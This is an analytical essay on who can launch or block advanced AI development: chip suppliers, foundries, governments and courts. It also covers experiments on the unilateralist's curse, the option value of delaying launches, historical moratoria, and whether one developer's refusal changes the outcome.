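**Suppliers of chipmaking machines.** The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial source of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. It is also the largest maker of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML could stop a country from building new factories for the best chips by refusing to sell it machines. It could not disable the chips that developers already have, but it could gradually reduce the output of existing factories by refusing to service their machines.

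China has the most reason of any country to find a way around ASML. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun making its own immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put China's output at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130, and reported that China's EUV prototype had not produced any chips. In October a Shanghai start-up unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source, while ASML's production machines use several hundred watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put the source three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of a machine. ASML's refusal could therefore hold back China's most advanced chip production for some years, but probably not for decades.

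Using this power may also make it end sooner. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports a warning from ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, that tighter American restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. Dassen has an interest in saying so, since ASML expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China. His argument is still plausible, because a Chinese chipmaker that can buy ASML's machines has less reason to buy inferior domestic ones.

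Governments also have a say in where ASML's machines go. Export controls already keep its most advanced machines out of China, and the US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would extend the ban to immersion DUV machines and their servicing. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* reports that allies would get 150 days to align their own controls before facing American restrictions on their companies' equipment.

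The Dutch government has rejected the bill, citing its sovereignty (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister would reportedly ask Washington not to enforce it and might consider countermeasures, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. When a sale needs permission from both governments, either can stop it. The dispute is over whether the United States should have that power over a Dutch company's machines, and each government is considering its own security and trade as well as the common good.

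**Chip foundries.** Foundries manufacture chips that other companies design. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, including Nvidia's. If it refused an order, the customer would soon run short of new chips, but the customer's existing data centres would keep running for years. The customer could also redesign its chips for Samsung or Intel to make, though this would take a year or more and the chips might be worse. A foundry is therefore most able to block a developer that needs to expand quickly, and least able to block one that already has enough computing power to build the dangerous system.

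A government can use the law to stop a company on its territory for as long as it has the political will to enforce it. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the United States can act against its own leading developers within weeks. Developers may respond by lobbying or by moving abroad.

Blocking foreign developers is harder for a government. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, describes large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China through Singapore. Chinese companies have also used data centres outside China, a practice the US Department of Commerce has now moved to stop. Enforcement depends on who holds office and who influences them. Reiners credits Jensen Huang with persuading President Trump to enforce the existing controls loosely, and writes that even if the MATCH Act passes, the White House could decline to apply the Act's toughest provisions.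 Other governments can also retaliate. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, and European companies suffered too.

A court can order a developer to stop training or releasing a model if the law gives it grounds. A temporary order may last weeks or months, and a permanent one lasts until a higher court overturns it or the legislature changes the law. But the order normally binds only the parties to the case. Rivals can continue, particularly in other countries, so an order against A alone may do no more than A's own restraint would have done. A court can also block restraint by striking down a government's ban on training large models, which frees every developer covered by the ban to build again.

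Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that AI researchers have almost no formal power to stop the military use of their work. They propose that universities and funders create committees with a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over inquiry or publication. To limit mistaken or arbitrary vetoes, the committees would decide collectively, allow appeals, and act only on grounds defined in advance, such as credible evidence of a military use.

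Such a committee could keep its own university's work out of a weapon, but an army could often get similar work elsewhere. Sahoo and colleagues recognise that competitors undercut institutions that hold back. A committee's refusal would be a veto only if its university had something the army couldn't replace. Otherwise it would be unilateral restraint, even if the university called it a veto in its rules.

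## How people behave when one person can decide for all

The models of launching and vetoing show what happens if people follow their own estimates, or if they allow perfectly for what others may know. Real people could do either, or something in between. Lewis, Allen and colleagues tested this in eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary studies with another 847 (*It Only Takes One*, 2024).

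Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. The participants shared a goal but had different information about whether some event would serve it, and any one of them could make the event happen. Lewis and colleagues give the real example of a team that synthesised and published the genome of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Other researchers might have held back for fear of making biological weapons easier to build, but the genome became public once one team published it.

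People acted too often overall. Many went ahead when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. People also sometimes passed up an action that looked worthwhile because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, but this tendency was usually weaker.

### The game with two boxes

The fifth experiment was a game about guessing where a prize is. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, rebuilt it as a computer simulation, using formulas that approximate what the participants did. In the simulation, a round goes as follows:

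1. A prize of one cent or one dollar is in box A or box B, with equal probability.
2. Each player privately receives a clue that points to one of the boxes. The clue has a strength between 51% and 100%, which is the chance that it is right.
3. Each player has already settled on a cutoff. A player whose clue points to B, and is at least as strong as the cutoff, chooses B.
4. If anyone chooses B, the group opens B. Otherwise it opens A. The group gets the prize only if it opens the right box.

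A player who ignored everyone else would choose B whenever the clue pointed to B, since even a clue that is 51% likely to be right makes B the better bet. But as with a launch, the player's choice matters only if all the others hold back, and their holding back is evidence for A.

Suppose there are three players, your clue points to B with a strength of 80%, and the other two use a cutoff of 76%. Each of them would hold back 94% of the time if the prize were in A, and 57% of the time if it were in B. If both hold back, the chance that the prize is in B falls from 80% to about 60%, so you should still choose B. If there are twenty-nine others and they all hold back, the chance falls below one in 100,000, because at least one of them would almost certainly have had a clue strong enough to act on if the prize were in B.

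The best cutoff rises with the number of players. If everyone uses the same cutoff, the best one is about 75% for three players and 95% for thirty. According to Baldava's formulas, the participants' average cutoff was about 76% in groups of three playing for a cent, and would be less than one percentage point higher in groups of thirty. The table shows how often a group would open the right box if all its players used the average cutoff, and if they all used the best one.

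| Players and prize | Average cutoff | Best cutoff | Right box, average cutoff | Right box, best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, one cent | 76% | 75% | 82% | 82% |
| 3 players, one dollar | 80% | 75% | 81% | 82% |
| 30 players, one cent | 76% | 95% | 59% | 94% |
| 30 players, one dollar | 81% | 95% | 66% | 94% |

One player deciding alone would be right about 75% of the time. Thirty players with thirty clues would therefore do worse than one player with one clue, although their combined clues are enough to be right almost every time.

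The true result for thirty players would be worse, because individual cutoffs in Baldava's model vary widely around the average. About three players in thirty would act on less than 60% confidence, and any one of them could commit the whole group. Allowing for this variation lowers the 59% in the table to about 55%, only slightly better than chance.

The participants wanted much more than 51% confidence before choosing B, and in groups of three they came close to the best cutoff. But they seem to have got there by luck, because they did not raise their cutoffs sharply in a larger group, as people would if they were working out what the others' silence meant. Eyster and Rabin's account of the winner's curse would predict this mistake.

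### Avoiding sole responsibility

The size of the prize shouldn't affect the cutoff, because a larger prize makes both kinds of mistake costlier by the same factor. Yet the participants wanted about four points more confidence before choosing B when the prize was a dollar rather than a cent.

Responsibility aversion would explain this. Lewis and colleagues found that it reduces excess unilateral action when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high. Judging by Baldava's figures, people in a group of three playing for a dollar may even be slightly too cautious. But four extra points close only a small part of the nineteen-point gap in a group of thirty.

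The number of people may matter because it affects who else could share the blame. Suppose you choose B and the prize turns out to be in A. If everyone uses the average cutoff, the chance that you were the only one to choose B is 89% with two other players and 19% with twenty-nine. This explanation is a guess about what the participants were thinking, but it fits other evidence that people care how much their own action mattered. *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* starts from the idea that people want to be responsible for good events and not for bad ones. It defines a measure of how much each person's action contributed to an outcome that several people, and perhaps chance, brought about. In a laboratory experiment, the measure predicted how responsible participants thought each person was.

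Fear of blame is a poor substitute for thinking about what others know. It gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse in a small group, but it would also hold back someone who was the only person able to act and so faced no such curse. A lone player who insisted on 76% confidence would open the right box 68% of the time instead of 75%. This responsibility aversion also resembles omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from action as worse than equal harm from inaction, although someone could want to avoid sole blame without holding that view.

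### Juries in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested how people vote when one objector can block a decision. Volunteers in groups of three or six faced a choice like a jury's, and each had private evidence about whether the imaginary defendant was guilty. Some groups needed a unanimous vote to convict and others a majority, and some groups could talk before voting.

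Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of members voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted roughly this kind of strategic voting.

However, they also predicted that unanimous juries would convict more innocent people than majority juries, and in the experiment unanimous juries convicted fewer. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the votes and the verdicts with quantal response equilibrium, a version of game theory in which people make mistakes but make worse ones less often.

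A modest departure from perfect strategy can reverse the result. In one example, six jurors each have evidence that is right 75% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely. In theory, a juror with evidence of innocence should vote to convict 64% of the time under unanimity. The jury would then convict 15% of innocent defendants, compared with 4% if four votes were enough to convict and everyone followed their own evidence. But if jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict only 40% of the time, the unanimous jury convicts just 3% of the innocent. It also acquits 62% of the guilty, compared with 17% under the four-vote rule.

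If developers with a veto over AI behaved like these volunteers, they would block both harmful and good launches more often than the theory of strategic voting implies. That is somewhat reassuring for a government that relies on vetoes mainly for safety.

In the box game, people barely responded to the number of others who might know more, whereas many of the jurors voted as if they had thought carefully about what the others knew. Those jurors may have voted against their own evidence because they reasoned better than the people in the box game, or because they didn't want to be the only person blocking the decision. It's impossible to tell which from the votes alone. If they were avoiding sole responsibility, the same aversion would make people less willing both to launch alone and to block alone.

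### Starting and blocking have not been compared

None of these experiments directly compares cases where one person can start an action with cases where one person can block it, and no other experiment seems to. Guarnaschelli and colleagues compared unanimity with majority rule. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports paired experiments on jury voting, but they varied whether people voted at the same time or in turn. Comparing the box game with the jury experiments doesn't settle the question either, because the tasks and the evidence differ.

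A small change to the box game would directly test whether people veto too readily to the same degree that they launch too readily. In one version, the group would open A unless somebody chose B, and in the other it would open B unless somebody chose A. The experimenters would describe B as a new project in both versions and give the same kinds of clues and prizes. Because the two versions are mirror images, the best cutoff for thirty players would be 95% in each. If people wanted 80% confidence before starting B but only 65% before blocking it, that would show that they treat launching and objecting as different kinds of act. Until somebody runs such an experiment, only mathematics supports the claim that people are equally prone to both errors.

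### How far the findings apply to AI developers

Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, and they know that the stakes are high. Lewis and colleagues found that responsibility aversion restrains people most under these conditions. But the prospect of sole responsibility is what restrains them, and a developer that expects a rival to launch within months can tell itself that the outcome won't be its doing. A race could therefore remove this restraint when it is most useful.

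Some of the participants were AI researchers, which makes it harder to dismiss the results as the errors of amateurs. Still, participants risked nothing by responding to a scenario, and the largest prize in the box game was a dollar. Much higher stakes might make people think harder, but not necessarily well. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) found that people do badly at a different problem, dividing resources among several threats to maximise the chance that humanity survives all of them.

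Commercial motives probably make matters worse. Lewis and colleagues gave everyone in their experiments the same goal, which isolates errors of judgement. An AI company that stands to profit from a launch has a reason to accept weaker evidence of safety than a player in the box game. The prospect of lawsuits and a damaged reputation gives it a reason to be careful, but can't do much to deter it from risking a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

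Companies also decide through teams and boards, and groups don't always behave like their members. *Paternalism in Groups* (2023) describes experiments in which people could intervene in somebody else's choice. Groups intervened less than individuals, and in their chat logs, the difference already appeared in the first proposal, before discussion could have changed anyone's mind. People who would have intervened on their own often didn't suggest it in front of others. A safety committee might likewise hesitate to stop a colleague's project, even if most members privately wanted to. The comparison is loose, though, because interfering in one person's choice is very different from preventing a risk to everyone.

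The team's voting rule can also affect how much it contributes. Sauermann and Glassmann (2014) had groups play a public goods game, in which contributing helps everybody but each player gains by leaving it to the others. Groups that decided by majority contributed about as much as individuals did, and groups that needed unanimity contributed significantly less. If a company that pauses gives up some of its own gain for everyone's safety, requiring its whole board to agree could make a pause less likely.

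Developers also face the choice again with each new model. They can learn from earlier releases and from watching their rivals, which may correct some mistakes people make in a single round. But the risks accumulate. Even a group of three using the average cutoff for a one-cent prize wrongly opens B in about 8% of rounds, so over ten rounds it has a 58% chance of doing so at least once. The players lose a cent each time and keep playing. If one wrong launch could end the game, a developer's run of safe releases might be weak evidence that its cutoff was high enough.

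According to Baldava, one of the main remedies Lewis and colleagues suggest is to limit how many people can act alone. In the one-cent game, cutting the number from thirty to three would raise the chance of opening the right box from 59% to 82% without anyone reasoning better. A licensing system that kept the number of AI developers small could work the same way, though it would also concentrate control of the technology.

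## Whether a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken launch

If one of the five developers wrongly vetoes a good system in March, all five can vote again the following March, but nobody will be left to reconsider if they launch a bad system and it kills everyone. Waiting therefore seems to have an advantage that the symmetrical model leaves out, because the model's error rates for launching and vetoing treat each mistake as final. The advantage shrinks if the developers learn nothing while they wait, and it can disappear if waiting means they lose the chance to launch at all.

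A developer can also reverse some launches. It can withdraw a faulty model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose copies have already spread.

### The value of waiting to find out

In the 1970s, economists worked out the argument for waiting, using wild land as their example. Damming a valley destroys its wilderness permanently, while waiting a year leaves both options open. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that building now therefore has an extra disadvantage, because it gives up the chance to act on what people learn later. The value of keeping that chance is called the option value of waiting (strictly, quasi-option value), and it exists even for people who are indifferent to risk.

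Suppose A has finished a system that is as likely to be good as bad. If A launches today, a good system is worth 100 and a bad one −80. If A launches in a year, a good system is worth only 90, because a year of benefits is lost, and a bad one is still worth −80. Launching today is worth 10 on average, and launching in a year without having learned more about the system is worth 5, so A seems to have no reason to wait.

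But suppose a year of tests would show for certain which kind of system it is. A would then launch only a good one, and waiting would be worth 45. The option value is 45 minus 5, or 40.

That result depends on A being unable to reverse a launch. If A could switch off a bad system after a year, with only 5 units of harm done, launching at once would be worth 47.5, more than waiting. The result also depends on how accurate the tests are. If they are right 75% of the time, waiting is worth about 24, still more than launching today, but if they are right less than 59% of the time, A should launch today. If A is already 90% sure that the system is good, launching is worth 82 and waiting only 81, even with perfect tests.

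The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It adds that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as its benefits, as when someone buys a fishing fleet that has no other use. So the argument doesn't automatically favour waiting.

A pause that also stopped safety research might fail the third condition. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats this as a serious design problem. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the main purpose of restraint is to gain time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of that research needs advanced systems to study, so a total halt would gain time but prevent some of the research that time was meant for.

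Bostrom models how safety tests affect timing and finds that the best plan is to launch early if the tests keep going well and later if they don't, rather than to fix a date in advance. He points out that the tests have value only if decision-makers will act on the results. A company that would launch in June whatever the tests showed gets no option value from waiting until then.

### Five developers with more than one chance

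Suppose the five developers reconsider the same system once a year, each making a new estimate with an independent error. If any one of them can launch, the probability that nobody launches a bad project (V = −1) in a single year is 42.2%. Over three years, that probability falls to 0.4215^3, or 7.5%, so there is a 92.5% chance that somebody has launched it by the third round.

If any one of them can block, a good project (V = +1) is blocked 57.8% of the time in the first round. The chance that it is blocked three times in a row is 0.5785^3, or 19.4%, so it has an 80.6% chance of going ahead by the third round.

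| Approvals needed, out of five | Bad project launched by round 3 | Bad project launched by round 10 | Good project still waiting after round 3 | Good project still waiting after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can launch) | 92.5% | 99.98% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 3 (majority) | 9.0% | 27.0% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 5 (anyone can block) | 0.03% | 0.1% | 19.4% | 0.4% |

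Repeated voting makes the first rule worse and the last one better, because voting stops after a launch but continues after a veto. It also weakens the case for majority voting, which did best in a single round. Over ten rounds, majority voting approves the bad project 27% of the time. Requiring four approvals cuts this to 2.7% but delays about one good project in five by at least a year.

These results assume that each developer's error is new each year. If the errors never changed, later rounds would repeat the first, and the bad project would stay at 57.8% and the good one at 42.2%. If half the variance of each error were permanent and half were new each year, the figures would be about 86% and 72% by the third round. In practice, developers do get new test results and new staff, but someone with a mistaken theory of how AI systems behave may hold it for years.

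The calculation also assumes that there will be another round. If each failed vote carries a 1% chance that the developers never vote again, the veto rule permanently loses 1.4% of good projects. It loses 12% if the chance is 10%, and 41% if the chance is 50%. Whether a delay is easier to correct than a launch therefore depends mostly on how likely each year of delay is to remove the choice.

### How a delay can become final

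Nobody can bring back the people who die during a delay, but their deaths don't prevent A from launching next year. In the two-period example, these deaths are part of the 10 units that a good system loses by being late, so they increase the loss from waiting and affect how long to wait.

A catastrophe from another source could remove the option to build AI later. An engineered pandemic during a pause might kill everyone, or wreck the industries that make advanced chips. Carlsmith accepts that such risks continue during a delay, and adds that the risks from synthetic biology are plausibly rising as AI systems advance. That last point supports both sides, because a pause in AI would presumably slow part of the rise.

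A ban might also outlast the reasons for it. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire, including that it gradually becomes permanent and humanity never gets the benefits of superintelligence. The list also includes development going underground, and an overhang, in which computing power accumulates during the pause and makes the eventual deployment more explosive. All of these would be bad, but they can't all happen fully at once, because humanity hasn't given up AI if developers evade the ban or resume with a jump when it ends.

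### Would development start again?

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the essayist wolajacy (2026) expects that AI development would not simply resume after a pause, and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. On this account, only Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and rising investment drive AI forward, and investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. A pause would break the momentum and make investors hard to win back, probably causing an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up.

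This argument is better evidence that a restart would be slow than that it would never happen. If Moore's law continues, an AI project that needs a financial boom today may later fit within an ordinary company's budget. Chip progress might slow without AI companies' orders, so the wait could be long. But AI research has already recovered from two winters, one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s.

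Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of not restarting AI development for an extremely long time after a pause, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to someone on fire not wanting the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also objects that the worry assumes present-day society is much more capable of acting than any later one, so that the decision has to be made now. She admits that the opposing view seems so strange to her that she may be missing something.

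She may be missing the case in which people remember AI and want it but can't have it. A government could use its power over AI to suppress anyone who proposed a restart, or a treaty might require countries that benefit from the ban to consent to lifting it. Her argument addresses the fear that humanity would lose interest, but does little to allay the fear of an authority that nobody can remove.

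Such an authority would need to keep control almost everywhere for a very long time. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could easily last even several decades, because many actors could develop AI, a new government might leave the agreement, and research on algorithms is hard to detect. Carlsmith also notes that as algorithms improve, any computing power the ban fails to control becomes more useful for building AI. These problems make a long pause hard to maintain, but they are also reasons to doubt that a mistaken pause would be permanent, unless its enforcers became far more powerful than any existing international body.

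The best-known advocates of a ban, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, don't want it to last forever. On the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* describes a plan to gain time, perhaps decades, for biotechnology to produce much more intelligent people who could then build superintelligence safely. However, Bostrom notes that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no time limit. If the biotechnology fell short, the ban would continue by default, and they would have no special power to end it.

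### Earlier moratoria and how they ended

The 1974–75 moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the most encouraging precedent for correcting a delay. It lasted about seven months and covered the kinds of experiment that looked most dangerous. Scientists ended it at Asilomar by agreeing on rules that matched precautions to risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, after experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. By 1982, diabetics could get insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. The delay did little harm, and the scientists who called for it had planned how to end it. But the researchers who paused their work also wanted to resume it, and they helped write the rules. AI developers under a ban imposed by others might have no part in writing the rules.

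Human reproductive cloning shows that restraint can also last. The birth of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, made it a practical possibility, yet nearly thirty years later nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person. Britain made it a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it. The United States has no federal ban, so law can't be the whole explanation. Moral disgust helped, and so did the danger to the child, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. There was also very little to gain. Infertile couples had other treatments, and researchers who wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells found in 2006 and 2007 that they could reprogram ordinary cells instead. Few people have pressed to end the restraint on cloning, whereas governments and companies would press very hard to resume building AI.

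Nuclear power is the most worrying case because it was valuable and many countries still gave it up. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and the last Italian reactors closed in 1990. A government that wanted to bring it back lost another referendum in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. The government did not approve a draft law to allow it again until 2025. Germany decided on a phase-out around 2000, postponed it in 2010, dropped the postponement after Fukushima and closed its last three reactors in 2023. In both countries, Fukushima renewed public opposition just as politicians were trying to relax the policy. An AI ban could persist in the same way if every attempt to lift it coincided with an alarming incident.

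The US nuclear regulator approved no new reactor between 1978 and 2012, although the country never banned nuclear power. Utilities had started cancelling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. When construction resumed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the two new reactors took about seven years longer than planned and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because the industry had lost its experienced workers and suppliers. This supports wolajacy's point that a stopped industry is hard to restart, but also Grace's, since the industry did restart.

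Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident. Stricter rules later allowed reactors to restart, and the first did so in 2015, but by 2025 only 14 of 33 usable reactors were running again.

None of these restraints was a worldwide ban on something that many powerful actors badly wanted. France, China and South Korea kept building reactors while Italy had none, so humanity never lost the technology and Italy could always buy it back. A global halt on AI would leave no such reserve of working expertise. But the longest restraints in this history were local and lasted only decades, and no technology has been under modern regulation long enough to distinguish a very long delay from a permanent one. Historians also tend to overlook technologies that people abandoned early, which makes lasting restraint look rarer than it is.

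Developers could make a pause less likely to become permanent by preserving the means to resume. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause by one company that moves its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to stop. For agreements among states, Carlsmith wants the plan to include standards for approving the next stage of development from the beginning, with a new decision at each stage. He expects this to be hard, because countries that evaluate each other's systems may have to share secret algorithms. Rival governments might find it much easier to agree on a simple halt and decide later on the conditions for ending it, but that kind of agreement is the most likely to last longer than anyone intended.

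## When one developer's refusal changes the outcome

The recombinant DNA moratorium held because a whole field stopped at once. A developer that refuses alone to build AI may make no difference, delay it by a few months, or let a more reckless rival build it first. The outcome depends largely on how the developers' separate efforts combine.

### How separate efforts combine

Economists call something a public good if everyone can enjoy it whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. They used to assume that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest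 contribution counts.

The economist Scott Barrett applied all three rules to relations between countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Knowledge of how to make polio vaccines was a best-shot good, because researchers in the United States developed them for Americans and the whole world could then use them. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the effort fails if the disease survives in even one country. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' cuts, since it doesn't matter where the cuts take place.

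One developer's success is enough for AI to get built, so building AI follows the best-shot rule and keeping it unbuilt follows the weakest-link rule. But the date AI arrives depends partly on the sum of developers' efforts, because they learn from each other's papers, products and former employees. One refusal can therefore delay AI without preventing it.

The safety of a world with several AI systems probably lies between the extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) analysed "weaker-link" goods, which follow a milder version of Hirshleifer's rule. If four careful developers could contain some of the damage from a fifth, the least careful would matter most but wouldn't determine the outcome alone.

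Barrett also describes when one country's refusal could prevent a best-shot project. A country will probably pay for such a project if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Suppose an AI system costs $100 billion and is worth $150 billion to country A but only $80 billion to each of the others. If A refuses, no other country has a reason to build the system alone, so it gets built only if some of them share the cost, as European countries did for the physics laboratory CERN. But if the system is worth $110 billion to country B, B will probably build it even if A refuses.

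Hirshleifer found that the usual shortage of public goods is much less severe under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can leave the work to others, and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

This seems encouraging for a joint refusal to build AI, but such a refusal depends on what the last participant wants. Once every other country has eliminated smallpox, the last one has a strong reason to eliminate it too, because it can then stop vaccinating. When every other AI developer is holding back, the last one might instead be tempted to launch, since it would have the whole market. If it expects a launch to be disastrous for itself too, the developers only need assurance that everyone else will hold back. If it expects to profit, they also need a way to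 enforce the agreement.

### What a refusal can change

The delay a refusal causes can be much shorter than the refusal. If A would have finished in March and B finishes in May, A's refusal delays AI by two months, even if A never builds anything again. It might not delay AI at all. Barrett describes how countries that cut pollution raise their own industries' costs, which shifts production to countries that haven't cut theirs, an effect economists call leakage. Similarly, if A stops, its researchers, customers and chip orders may go to B and speed it up. But B may instead slow down once it no longer has to compete with A.

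A developer's refusal to build AI changes who builds it first only if that developer would otherwise have been first. The developer that takes its place may be more or less careful than the one that refused.

A also loses some influence over safety practice and policy. A leading developer can show its rivals that a safety measure is practical, and it can advise legislators from recent experience. But if A has to build whatever its rivals build to keep this influence, it will have trouble using that influence to persuade anyone to stop.

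Finally, a refusal sets an example. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a policy review led the United States to renounce biological weapons unilaterally. President Nixon announced the decision in 1969, and it helped to bring about the international ban that opened for signature in 1972. But it didn't stop the main rival, the Soviet Union, which signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The example was also fairly easy for the United States to set, because it still had nuclear weapons.

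### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose A's system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and its rivals' systems 14%. A's refusal has a 20% chance of changing who arrives first, which adds 20% of the 4-point difference, or 0.8 percentage points, to the risk. It also delays the first arrival by three months. Each month of safety research lowers the risk by 0.1 point, so the delay subtracts 0.3 point. Overall, the refusal raises the risk by 0.5 point. If the rivals were as careful as A, only the delay would matter, and the refusal would lower the risk by 0.3 point.

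The refusal also leaves the world exposed to three more months of background risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year and AI would have removed all of it, the delay adds only 0.025 percentage points. Fifty years of exposure would add nearly 5 percentage points, but a critic who blames A for that has to show that A's refusal delayed AI by fifty years.

A simple model of a race produces the same probability and delay. Suppose five developers would each take five years on average to finish, and each is equally likely to succeed in any month that it is still trying. The first of the five finishes after 12 months on average, and A is first one time in five. Without A, the first of the other four finishes after 15 months on average. The table shows the results for more or fewer developers, counting background risk and assuming that safety research keeps lowering the risk at the same rate.

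| Developers, including A | Chance that A would have been first | Average delay if A refuses | Change in risk, less careful rivals | Change in risk, equally careful rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 months | −0.8 points | −2.8 points |
| 3 | 33% | 10 months | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 20% | 3 months | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 3 weeks | +0.3 | −0.1 |

As the number of rivals grows, the delay caused by developer A's refusal shrinks faster than the chance that A would have been first. With two developers, the refusal matters mainly because it delays AI. With ten, it hardly delays AI, and the refusal matters mainly if the rivals are much more or much less careful than A.

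Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result. With five developers, A's refusal raises the risk only if the rivals' systems carry a risk above about 11.4%. A would have to estimate the rivals' risk itself.

A's influence on its rivals and the example set by its refusal could easily outweigh everything else. If A would have persuaded its rivals to adopt measures that lower the risk by 0.2 points, its leaving raises the risk by about 0.7 points in total. But if its refusal also has a 10% chance of starting a joint pause that lowers the risk by 8 points, that is an expected reduction of 0.8 points, and refusing slightly lowers the risk overall. Nobody knows how to measure either effect well.

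### "If I don't, someone else will"

People who go ahead with dangerous work often say that someone else would have done it anyway. Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons (2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his contribution to a 1975 symposium with M. J. Scott-Taggart). The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this work but says, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. Glover points out that someone will always work as a hired killer or a torturer too, so the argument would excuse almost anything.

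Yet the argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges acts only by their consequences. The problem, as Kagan (2011) puts it in *Do I Make a Difference?*, is that such a view can condemn an act only when it makes a difference.

Glover accepts this and looks for less obvious differences. The person who would take the job instead probably doesn't choose work for its social value, so a scientist who refuses can do more good elsewhere than the replacement would have done. A principled refusal may lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without seeming a hypocrite. Each refusal can also make the next more likely, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it, but it is hard to predict when such a spiral will start.

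Glover concedes that these effects won't always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do more good by taking the job, while someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have much more influence by refusing it. A leading AI developer is more like Russell, because governments, investors and rivals all notice what it does.

The replacement argument applies to benefits as well as harms. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that I can save either J's life or K's arm, and that someone else will certainly save J if I don't. I should save K's arm, because nobody else can. So if a developer excuses the danger of its system by saying that its rivals would have built one anyway, it can't take credit for the cures those rivals would have brought.

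Parfit also thought the argument left something out. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither makes him worse off, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit answered in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. If five developers each launch a system that would have been fatal by itself, all five belong to the group that did the harm. This is one way to understand complicity, or sharing in a wrong that would have happened without you.

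Parfit attributed a harm to the smallest group of people who could have prevented it by all acting differently. Suppose E is determined to build AI whatever A does, and A builds only to get a safer system out first. If E had held back, A would have too, so on Parfit's account the harm is E's alone. Many developers would like to be in A's position. But if E is also building only because of A, either of them could have stopped both by refusing, and neither can say that AI would have been built anyway.

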